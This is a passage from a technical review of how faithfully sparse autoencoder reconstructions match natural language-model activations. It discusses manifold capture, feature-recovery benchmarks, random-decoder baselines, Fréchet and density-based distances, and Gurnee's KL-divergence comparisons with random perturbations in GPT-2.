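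Even the best-scoring SAEs must have made errors on nearly every sample. The eight shapes have an average intrinsic dimension of about 1.6, so a sum of four points has six or seven degrees of freedom, while four active latents have only four. How typical the reconstructions are depends on whether those errors moved them along the manifolds or away from them.

### Spanning a subspace and staying on the manifold

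The restricted $R^2$ doesn't answer that question. For example, two SAEs, each with decoder directions that span the plane of a circle of radius 1, can both explain 99% of the variance in points on that circle. The first rotates each point by 0.1 radians, so every reconstruction is still exactly on the circle. The second moves each point 10% of the way towards the centre, so every reconstruction is 0.1 inside the circle. That distance is 10,000 times the standard deviation of the noise in Bhalla and colleagues' data.

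Spanning the right subspace is a weaker achievement than either of these. Decoder directions that span a circle's plane can also produce the circle's centre and points a thousand units away. Capture at a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the reconstruction near the original, and therefore near the manifold. But Bhalla and colleagues report an average of squared errors, not distances from the manifold.

They offer some visual evidence: they grouped latents that tend to fire together, decoded through one group at a time and obtained recognisable versions of all eight shapes. This makes large distortions unlikely, but a circle that had shrunk by 10% would still be recognisable. The same data would allow a direct test. For each reconstruction, a researcher could search over six or seven coordinates for the closest sum of points on the four manifolds that produced the original. This would give an upper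 limit on the reconstruction's distance from the nearest possible activation, and repeating the search over all 194,580 possible sets of four manifolds would give the exact distance.

The paper discusses leaving the manifold only in other cases. One is steering with a single latent, which moves an activation along a straight line and off a curved set. Another is a different kind of SAE whose latents must sum to one. It can return only weighted averages of landmark points, which generally don't lie on a curved set.

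Bhalla and colleagues also applied the restricted $R^2$ to Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of SAE that each explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, the score levelled off only once they had included far more latents than the embedding dimension, so they place these SAEs in the dilution regime. As they added latents, the reconstruction filled in the curve with straight pieces, much as in the circle-and-chord example. A gap between the reconstruction and the manifold is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure how thick the real manifold is.

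### Adding latents to one manifold

With more latents, an SAE can cover a curve in shorter pieces, but those latents are then unavailable for anything else. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat this as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ of the SAE's $N$ latents, the expected loss is

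$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A simple on-off feature needs only one latent, but the loss on a manifold can keep falling slowly as latents are added, for instance as $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ latents. If a manifold is present on half of all inputs, $\beta = 0.05$, and 10,000 latents already represent it, one more lowers the expected loss by about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Using that latent for a new on-off feature that occurs once in a million inputs would lower the loss by at most $1 \times 10^{-6}$, so training favours using it for the manifold.

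The number of features an SAE finds depends on how quickly features become rare. Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequency follows $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If all features are manifolds with the same $\beta$, and $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, a much smaller $\beta$ and one manifold among the on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

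Their training runs suggest that this may not happen in practice. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, SAEs with an L1 penalty behaved as if $\beta$ were about 0.05, and some could use 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at roughly $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional feature, probably one positive and one negative latent per axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in real models vary in intensity. In Gemma Scope, they found few nearly identical decoder directions, and in the one SAE where they inspected such pairs, one latent of each pair was dead. They leave open whether real SAEs subdivide manifolds this heavily.

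Subdividing a manifold mostly doesn't make reconstructions less typical, since it narrows the gap between the straight pieces and the curved manifold. Reconstructions need not be atypical when the SAE misses rare features either. If features occur independently, removing one from an activation leaves a vector that the model could have produced from a text without that feature. Reconstructions of the variable-radius data are also less likely to be atypical, because the data fills a thick shell instead of a thin surface, and most small errors stay inside the shell.

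### Close reconstructions from the wrong features

An SAE can miss most of the true features even when its reconstructions are fairly close. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using data with no curved manifolds. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random positive weights. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They compared each true feature with the most similar decoder direction and counted the feature as recovered if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8.

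The tests covered TopK, JumpReLU and two variants of TopK, called BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the activation on its own. When the features' frequencies varied over about four orders of magnitude, all four architectures explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

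Such failures depend on the setup. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports near-perfect recovery in a toy model when the SAE has enough latents and a suitable L1 penalty. But Korznikov and colleagues also found poor recovery when reconstruction was better than the 71% in their first test. On data from *SynthSAEBench*, a BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance, yet the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was only 0.32.

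SynthSAEBench shows even more clearly that an SAE can reconstruct activations closely without recovering the true features. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built it, compared five SAE architectures. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one by one and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance and recovered the features less well.

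These results don't show that the reconstructions were atypical. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, positive combinations of the 3,200 directions can reach any point in the 100-dimensional space, so there is no manifold to leave, only more and less probable regions. The reconstructions' lengths needn't be unusual either. If an SAE explains 71% of the variance and has no bias in scale, its reconstructions have about 71% of the natural squared length, like samples with 14 active features instead of the usual 20. About one natural sample in ten has 14 or fewer.

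An SAE can produce typical reconstructions without recovering the true features, and recovering them doesn't guarantee typical reconstructions. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, an SAE with one latent for their sum can reconstruct every activation perfectly without representing either feature separately. An SAE with correct decoder directions can still activate two features that never occur together. SynthSAEBench would be useful for finding such combinations, because it arranges many features in trees where a "golden retriever" feature requires "dog", and "dog" excludes "bird". Its metrics assess each latent separately, so they don't count combinations that break these rules. However, they show that raising L0 makes latents fire more often when their feature is absent, which is one way such combinations could arise.

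### Random baselines on real activations

Real activations have no known list of features to recover, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions. With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept, and editing is the "Paris" and "Tokyo" test from SAEBench.

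| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Trained SAEs reconstructed better than the baselines in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, so their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong for reconstruction. Across the models, layers and SAE types they tested, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, and interpretability scores were close (0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.90 for the trained SAE). *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used the frozen-decoder baseline on numerical descriptions of places on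 Earth, also reports that trained SAEs reconstructed better than every baseline at every L0.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a different, learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which roughly halves the learned part, reduced explained variance to 0.691 but left probing at 0.637 and editing at 0.681. The baselines therefore show that good probing and editing scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

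These results give less evidence about whether the decoded vectors are typical, which Korznikov and colleagues did not test. The frozen decoder in the table used random directions drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations. Explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 when the directions were drawn uniformly instead. So some of the closeness between an SAE's reconstructions and the original activations can come from matching the activations' overall shape, without learning individual features.

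### How closely the artificial data resembles real activations

The artificial manifolds are much less crowded than the superposition hypothesis implies for real models. Bhalla and colleagues define manifolds as being in superposition when their embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space. If a line segment counts as one dimension, their 48 manifolds add up to 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, just short of superposition. The datasets with straight features are far more crowded, with 32 features per dimension in Korznikov and colleagues' dataset and 21 in SynthSAEBench.

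Bhalla and colleagues also gave every manifold the same size, because otherwise the SAE would have treated the small ones as noise. This made sense for a study of capture, but it removes the thin directions found in real activations, where small errors are most likely to be atypical. The near-absence of noise, by contrast, can exaggerate errors, because it makes the artificial manifolds so thin that even a tiny departure counts as enormous, while real manifolds may be thick enough to contain it.

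Only some results from artificial data have carried over to language models. *SynthSAEBench* matches the average length and spread of activations in a small language model, Pythia-160M, and reproduces several patterns from real SAEs, such as Matryoshka SAEs finding better latents despite worse reconstruction. But TopK's large advantage on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues now regard that advantage as an artefact of the simplified setup. Similarly, SAEs with a suitable L0 captured the artificial manifolds compactly, but every SAE that Bhalla and colleagues analysed on Llama showed dilution.

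Korznikov and colleagues argue that because three architectures fail on simple data, more realistic data would only make the task harder. Their argument is reasonable for feature recovery but doesn't extend to typicality. Greater crowding and uneven variances would probably make reconstructions less typical, but thicker manifolds would make the same errors matter less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation and overlap for a real model, so tests on artificial data can't show which effect is larger.

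## Comparing reconstructions with natural activations as distributions

A real model's manifold has no known formula, but researchers can sample it by running the model on text. They can then collect thousands of natural activations and thousands of reconstructions, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. This comparison doesn't match each reconstruction to its original, so an SAE that returned natural activations from other sentences would pass.

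Two samples of natural activations differ a little because they come from different tokens, so the distance between reconstructions and natural activations is informative only when compared with a baseline distance between two natural samples of the same size. Grant and colleagues use three sets: natural activations $H$, reconstructions $\hat{H}$, and the original activations $H'$ that the SAE reconstructed. $\hat{H}$ and $H'$ come from the same tokens, so if $\hat{H}$ lies farther from $H$ than $H'$ does, the choice of text can't be the reason. Luo and colleagues use the distance between training and validation activations as their baseline. Together, the two papers cover three SAEs, all trained on Llama models.

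### Fréchet distance

Luo and colleagues summarise each set by its mean and covariance and then compute the Fréchet distance, which treats both sets as normal distributions. Code on Hugging Face gives the formula as

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

If both sets vary along the same principal axes, with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_i$, the trace simplifies to $\sum_i (\sigma_i - \tau_i)^2$. The distance then combines the shift in the mean with the change in spread along each axis. Researchers in image generation often use this measure, but they normally report $d^2$ and still call it the Fréchet distance.

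Take again the evenly spread example, in which natural activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and an SAE explains 90% of the variance. The reconstructions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9} = 0.949$ along every axis, so

$$d^2 = 4{,}096 \times (1 - 0.949)^2 \approx 10.8$$

The square root of the Fréchet distance, 10.8, is 3.3, which is the distance $P^*$ in the earlier discussion of how much restoring lost variation reduces accuracy. The Fréchet distance depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times as long, the same contraction would give a distance of 1,080, so Fréchet distances from different models aren't comparable.

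The mean squared error in this example is 409.6, about 38 times $d^2$. The error can never be smaller than $d^2$, which is a lower limit on the mean squared distance the reconstructions must move to become the natural population. Moving each reconstruction back to its original is one way to do this, and the mean squared distance is then the error. An SAE with a tiny error therefore also has a tiny Fréchet distance. Most of the error in the example is lost information, which moves activations within the population without changing its overall shape much.

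Like squared error, the measure gives most weight to directions in which activations vary widely. If the natural standard deviation along a thin direction is 0.1 and the SAE's errors increase it to 1, that direction adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to $d^2$. A wide direction whose standard deviation shrinks from 10 to 9.1 adds the same amount. But the shrinkage reduces the spread by only 9%, while the increase puts a typical reconstruction about ten natural standard deviations from the mean along the thin direction.

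Massive activations can make this imbalance extreme. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token of each text cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Luo and colleagues left out that token, so their results for Llama-3.1-8B probably don't have this problem. Repeating their measurement on Qwen would also require removing the dominant direction.

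A low Fréchet distance is weak evidence that reconstructions are typical, because the formula uses only means and covariances. For example, activations split equally between $-1$ and $+1$ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their distance from a standard normal distribution is zero. Giglemiani and colleagues drew random points to match the mean and covariance of GPT-2's activations. These points would score close to the baseline, although GPT-2's later layers responded to them differently than to real activations. A distance well above the baseline is much stronger evidence that the distributions differ, because the means and covariances of two samples from the same population should differ only by chance.

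### A diffusion model for comparison

Luo and colleagues used SAE reconstructions as a point of comparison for their generator of activations, which is a diffusion model, a type of network familiar from image generation. To train it, they rescale each coordinate of the activations to mean 0 and variance 1, then mix an activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

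$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture $z_t$ and the proportion $t$, and predicts $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction. To generate a new activation, Luo and colleagues start from pure noise at $t = 1$ and repeatedly take a small step against the predicted direction until $t$ reaches 0.

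The diffusion model can avoid contraction even though squared error trains its network to predict averages, as it does an SAE. An SAE averages once over everything its code doesn't record, while the diffusion model averages again at every step. Suppose activations cluster at $-1$ and $+1$. From pure noise, the network predicts a point in between. But a mixture that happens to lean towards $+1$ more probably came from that cluster, so the next prediction leans further that way, and the process ends near $+1$ instead of at 0.

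The network treats each token separately and has no attention layers. For the Fréchet distances, Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations, using 1,000 steps for each. The real activations come from layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B and layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Llama Frechet Distance Reference Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each one comes from a random token position in a different document. Neighbouring tokens have related activations, so 50,000 tokens from a few hundred documents would contain much less information about the population.

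The table gives their results, with each distance's excess over the baseline in the last column.

| Vectors compared with natural activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1B** | | | |
| Other natural activations (baseline) | – | 0.22 | – |
| SAE reconstructions | 0.1 billion | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| Diffusion model, 3 layers | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Diffusion model, 6 layers | 0.9 billion | 0.61 | 0.39 |
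| Diffusion model, 12 layers | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion model, 24 layers | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| **Llama 8B** | | | |
| Other natural activations (baseline) | – | 2.60 | – |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.0 billion | 6.91 | 4.31 |
| Diffusion model, 6 layers | 3.4 billion | 5.93 | 3.33 |

The reconstructions of both SAEs differ in distribution from natural activations, with a distance of about nine times the baseline for Llama 1B and 2.7 times for Llama 8B.

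The comparison with the diffusion models is less clear. The SAE's excess is four to six times theirs on Llama 1B, but only about 30% larger on Llama 8B. The diffusion models are also bigger, with at least five times as many parameters as the SAE on Llama 1B and more than three times as many on Llama 8B. The SAEs have the advantage that each reconstruction starts from a real activation, while the diffusion models start from noise. However, only the diffusion models are trained to match the population. Their lower distance shows that a network can imitate the natural distribution better than these SAEs do, but not that an SAE of the same size could.

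A much cruder generator, a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance, would probably beat both. Its samples would score close to 0.22 on Llama 1B, well below the best diffusion model's 0.53, so the table's ranking doesn't measure realism.

The excess over the baseline is only a rough correction for sampling error, as the evenly spread example shows. For two independent samples of $n$ standard normal vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ much larger than $d$, the expected value of $d^2$ in the formula above is about

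$$\frac{d^2_{\text{dim}}}{2n} = \frac{4{,}096^2}{2 \times 50{,}000} \approx 168$$

where $d_{\text{dim}}$ is the number of dimensions. Comparing natural activations with an independent sample of the contracted reconstructions gives about 170. The excess is only 2, although the true distance is 10.8, because the reconstructions' smaller spread also reduces the sampling error. If the reconstructions came from the very activations they were compared with, the two sets would share their sampling error, and the result would be 10.8, far below the baseline of 168.

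Luo and colleagues took both the activations they reconstructed and their real reference set from the training data. To the extent that the two sets overlap, subtracting the full baseline understates how far the reconstructions are from natural activations. The effect is probably smaller than in the example, because the variance of real activations is concentrated in fewer directions, but it makes the excesses of 1.77 and 4.31 more likely to be too low than too high.

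The distances also don't show what is wrong with the reconstructions. They could come from contraction, a shifted mean, or variation in directions where natural activations vary little. Recomputing the distance after rescaling the reconstructions would distinguish simple contraction from the other causes. Reporting the formula's two terms separately would too, since contraction towards the mean leaves the first term at zero.

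### Measures based on individual vectors

Other measures avoid the assumption that activations are normally distributed by working directly with the distances between sampled vectors. Earth mover's distance is the average distance one would have to move the vectors in one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of $N$ vectors, it amounts to finding the cheapest one-to-one matching $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(H, \hat{H}) = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

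Unlike Fréchet distance, this measure can distinguish two clusters from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Grant and colleagues approximate it with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which blurs the matching slightly to make it faster to compute.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a single vector $v$ to the closest member of a reference set of natural activations. With enough references, it approximates the distance from $v$ to the manifold, but in thousands of dimensions even natural activations have no close neighbours.

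Grant and colleagues define two measures meant to compensate for such gaps. For local PCA distance, they take the nearest neighbours of each reference activation and find the few directions that account for at least 95% of the variation among them. These directions define a flat patch through the reference, and the score of $v$ is its distance from the closest patch. In the earlier circle example, a reconstruction at the midpoint of a chord was 0.034 inside the circle. Each patch there is the tangent line at a reference, so a reference directly outside the midpoint would give the reconstruction a score of 0.034. But if the references are 30 degrees apart, a natural point halfway between two of them also scores 0.034. The measure can therefore detect only errors larger than the distance by which the manifold curves away from the patches between references.

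For local linear reconstruction error, they try to rebuild $v$ from its neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$D_{\text{LLR}}(v) = \min_{w} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j x_j \Big\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j = 1$$

The weights can be negative, so with two neighbours, any point on the line through them scores zero, however far away it is. An average of the neighbours also scores zero, while a natural activation almost never does. Squared error encourages an SAE to average over similar activations, so this measure may fail to detect one of the most likely departures from the natural distribution.

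Kernel density estimation places a small normal distribution, or kernel, on every reference activation and adds them up. With $n$ references in $D$ dimensions and a kernel width of $h$, the density at $v$ is proportional to

$$\hat{p}(v) \propto \frac{1}{n h^D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - x_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Grant and colleagues report the negative logarithm of the density estimate, so a higher score means a less typical vector. They mention Silverman's rule as one way to choose the kernel width $h$. With 2,000 references in 4,096 dimensions, this rule makes each kernel nearly as wide as the whole cloud of activations, so the estimate can't show finer structure. With much narrower kernels, the nearest reference dominates the sum, and the score becomes little more than a nearest-neighbour distance.

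### How contracted vectors score

Contracted reconstructions score as more natural than natural activations on several of these measures. The table below shows approximate typical values for the evenly spread example, with 2,000 natural activations as references. The last column is for the mean of all activations, a vector that the model would never produce.

| Measure | Natural activation | Reconstruction | Mean activation |
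|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 64.0 | 60.7 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest reference | 87.5 | 85.2 | 61.5 |
| Log density, relative to a natural activation | 0 | +200 | +1,950 |

Nearest-neighbour distance has the weakness already described for density, because moving a vector towards the centre brings it closer to nearly all the natural activations. By either measure, the mean activation would be the most natural vector.

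Earth mover's distance has the same weakness when samples are small. Two natural activations are typically 90.5 units apart, and this varies by only about 1 unit, so even the best matching among 2,000 vectors isn't much better than a random one. A natural activation and a reconstruction are typically 88.2 units apart, so the reconstructions would have a smaller distance than the natural baseline.

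The example is extreme. If activations vary mainly in a few dozen directions, a few thousand samples cover them much better, and contraction can raise the scores, as it should. Researchers can also guard against the problem by comparing the full range of scores for reconstructions with the range for held-out natural activations, and treating unusually low scores as suspicious, as well as high ones.

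### Measurements on a Llama 3 SAE

Grant and colleagues tested whether several common interventions produce unnatural activations. One intervention replaced activations with SAE reconstructions without editing any latents, so their result concerns the reconstructions themselves. They used an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty on layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, apparently the only layer of that model with an SAE available through the SAELens library. They compared 2,000 of its reconstructions with 2,000 natural activations.

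Grant and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance between reconstructions and natural activations, computed over all 4,096 dimensions, was larger than the natural baseline. In an appendix figure, they also compare local PCA distance, local linear reconstruction error and kernel density scores with a natural baseline. They say that differences from natural activations don't by themselves make a method invalid, and they discuss separately when an unnatural activation does harm.

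If layer 25's activations were as evenly spread as in the example, contraction would have lowered the earth mover's distance, so something else, such as a shift in the mean, must have raised it. If they vary in far fewer directions, contraction could explain the whole increase, and shrinkage from the sparsity penalty would contribute to it. Massive activations could also affect the result, because a few very long vectors can contribute more to an average distance than thousands of ordinary ones, and Grant and colleagues do not mention excluding the first token. Repeating the measurement without tokens that have massive activations would show whether they affected the result.

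They also plotted both sets along the top two principal components, the directions in which the combined vectors vary most, and the reconstructions looked different from the natural activations. Luo and colleagues made a similar plot for their Llama 8B SAE, but its reconstructions were hard to tell apart from natural activations. The plots don't necessarily contradict each other, since they come from different SAEs at different layers, and one of the models has had instruction training.

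Separation in these plots is also more informative than overlap. If the reconstructions differ from natural activations by a constant shift of length $\delta$, and both sets are the same size, the shift adds $\delta^2/4$ to the combined variance along its direction. The shift will dominate the plot only if this added variance is large compared with the natural variation. Smaller shifts, and errors along low-variance directions, leave the plot nearly unchanged. SAEs also tend to reproduce the highest-variance directions best, so the two clouds would be expected to overlap even if the SAE made serious errors in other directions. For example, Luo and colleagues' Llama 8B reconstructions overlap with real activations in the plot but have a Fréchet distance 2.7 times the baseline.

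### Setting a threshold for single activations

Identifying unusual reconstructions requires a score for each one and a threshold. Mahalanobis distance is a popular score that measures how far an activation is from the mean of natural activations, scaled by their standard deviations, but a threshold that works in one dimension fails in thousands of dimensions. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for studying reward models, which score language models' outputs during training. The software fits a normal distribution to natural activations and by default flags an altered activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2.

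In one dimension, this threshold of 2 would flag about 5% of natural values. But the two reward models in the paper have 4,096-dimensional activations. If these activations are normally distributed, their Mahalanobis distance averages about $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a threshold of 2 would flag every natural activation. Flagging the highest 5% would require a threshold of about 65.2.

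Even a corrected upper threshold would not detect contraction. In the evenly spread example, Mahalanobis distance equals length, so the reconstructions have a distance of 60.7, below nearly every natural activation. A range from 62.6 to 65.4 would contain 95% of natural activations and exclude most of these reconstructions. For the reason given earlier, this range would still usually miss a large error along a single thin axis.

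Real activations aren't exactly normal, so it is safer to set the limits from the scores of held-out natural activations than from a formula. Estimating the covariance also requires a large sample. With 2,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 2,097 directions, so dividing by it is impossible. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids this, but the constant then largely determines the result.

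How well a score detects unusual activations also depends on the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of detecting images unlike a classifier's training images. They report the percentage probability that a method rates an unusual image as more unusual than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50. On a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance averaged 89.4 and a nearest-neighbour score averaged 87.4. On ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 87.2, but Mahalanobis distance fell to 74.0, and to 46.9 on one difficult set of images, slightly worse than guessing.

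These tests involve unusual inputs to image models rather than reconstructions of ordinary inputs, so the percentages don't apply to SAEs. They do show why an unremarkable score is hard to interpret. Before concluding that reconstructions are typical, a researcher should check that the measure detects known changes in the same layer, such as shifting or shrinking natural activations by a fixed amount.

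Luo and colleagues suggest another score, the diffusion model's prediction error on an activation. Researchers have used this error to judge how typical an image is, and a high error could likewise mark an unusual activation. The score would not depend on the normal distribution, but how reliable it is would depend on how well the diffusion model had learned the rarer kinds of activation.

### From populations to tokens

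The same difference between two populations can come from many reconstructions or only a few. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction. If an SAE shifts every reconstruction by 1 unit in that direction, $d^2$ is 1, and nearly all the reconstructions remain within the natural range. If it leaves 99% of them unchanged and shifts the other 1% by about 17 units, $d^2$ is still about 1, but the shifted reconstructions are far outside that range.

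The difference matters to anyone using SAEs. In the second case, most experiments would be unaffected, but any that depended on the affected tokens could be badly misleading. Those tokens might also have something in common, such as their position or a rare topic. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so typicality may also vary with position. A reference set drawn from random positions would average over that variation. Researchers could look for such patterns by scoring each reconstruction separately and grouping the scores by token, position and reconstruction error.

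The existing measurements also can't show how typicality changes with SAE quality. They cover only three SAEs, each trained with a different method on a different Llama model and layer (7, 15 and 25). A more useful experiment would hold the model and layer fixed and vary L0 and the number of latents. If the distance to natural activations fell steadily as explained variance rose, explained variance would be a reasonable substitute for typicality, at least for that layer. If two SAEs with equal explained variance had very different distances, researchers would need to report both measures.

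## Substituting reconstructions into the model and comparing them with equal-sized perturbations

Reconstructions can differ statistically from natural activations in ways that don't affect the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers substitute reconstructions into a forward pass and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. Almost any error changes them a little, so researchers also substitute a second vector at the same distance from the original activation and compare the two changes. If the reconstruction changes the probabilities much more than the second vector does, the direction of the SAE's error must be responsible, because the two errors are equally long.

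### The original experiment

The simplest comparison vector lies in a random direction:

$$x_{\text{rand}} = x + \epsilon u, \qquad \epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector with every direction equally likely, so the perturbation is isotropic. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) traces the debate to an experiment Wes Gurnee ran with such vectors earlier the same year. He used GPT-2 small and a public set of SAEs with 32 latents per residual stream dimension. Over 2 million tokens of text, he replaced the activations at one layer at a time and compared the resulting KL divergences. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions gave 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random perturbations. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological, though the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7 for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers.

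Shrinkage was an obvious possible explanation, since these SAEs had an L1 penalty and their reconstructions were too short. Gurnee tested it by keeping each activation's direction and reducing its length to that of the reconstruction. The KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching each reconstruction to the original length made the output slightly worse. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each component uses it, so it is not surprising that length alone matters little.

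This control doesn't rule out every effect of shrinkage. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty lowered latents of 1 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1. If their directions are perpendicular, this rotates their sum by about 5 degrees, and rescaling the sum to its original length doesn't undo the rotation.

Errors could also build up across a text, because an SAE may make similar errors on many tokens that reinforce each other, while random errors are independent and partly cancel. Gurnee therefore made the substitution at only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 texts and measured the output there and at the tokens that followed. The reconstruction still gave more than twice the KL divergence of a random vector at that token and, in every layer but the last, at the next one. Changing one token had a smaller absolute effect, but the ratio hardly depended on errors building up.

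Gurnee also took individual tokens at layer 6 and drew 500 random vectors for each, at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction. For many tokens, the reconstruction's KL divergence was close to the average for the random vectors, but for many others it was far higher. Some tokens had a large gap in several layers, but rare tokens were no more likely to have one than common tokens. The averages of 2.2 to 4.5 therefore include both ordinary and very damaging errors.

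### Why random directions do little damage

For a small change $\delta$ to an activation, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. An isotropic vector of length $\epsilon$ has an expected KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/d$, which depends on the average sensitivity over all $d$ directions. Within this approximation, a ratio of 4.5 means that SAE errors lie in directions 4.5 times as sensitive as the average.

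Gurnee suggested that this might be unremarkable. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and the rest don't affect the model's output. A random vector would have half of its squared length in the dimensions that have no effect, while the errors of an SAE trained on these activations would lie in the other 500. The SAE's error would then cause twice the KL divergence of a random vector of the same length. A ratio of 4.5 would require 78% of the dimensions to have no effect, leaving about 170 of GPT-2's 768. This is plausible, given the earlier estimate that only about seven of 4,096 directions at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B appreciably affect its final state.

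The superposition hypothesis suggests another explanation. If a model stores many overlapping features, its later layers need to ignore small interference, for instance by treating a feature as absent when its value falls below a threshold. A random vector of length 10 in 768 dimensions changes the value along any given direction by only about 0.36, which such a threshold could filter out. An error of the same length along a single feature's direction changes that feature's value by 10.

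On this account, a high KL divergence is partly a good sign for the SAE, because an SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong latent values would make such errors. Gurnee doubted that this was the full explanation. If it were, the reconstruction should nearly always cause a higher KL divergence than the 500 random vectors, but for many tokens the two were about the same. Lee and Heimersheim later found some support for the underlying idea. When they moved activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the text, the output changed more than when they moved them along isotropic random directions.

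SAEs may also leave out features that are active on nearly every token, because the L1 penalty would apply to them each time. Token position might be one such feature. Gurnee noted that GPT-2's position information spans about 20 dimensions, so recording it accurately could take some 20 active latents on every token. Omitting a feature removes all its information, while random noise slightly distorts every feature. Gurnee also considered insufficient training, features that no set of straight directions can capture, and peculiarities of GPT-2. Several of these causes could operate together, and none requires the reconstruction to be off-manifold.

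### A baseline that follows the natural correlations

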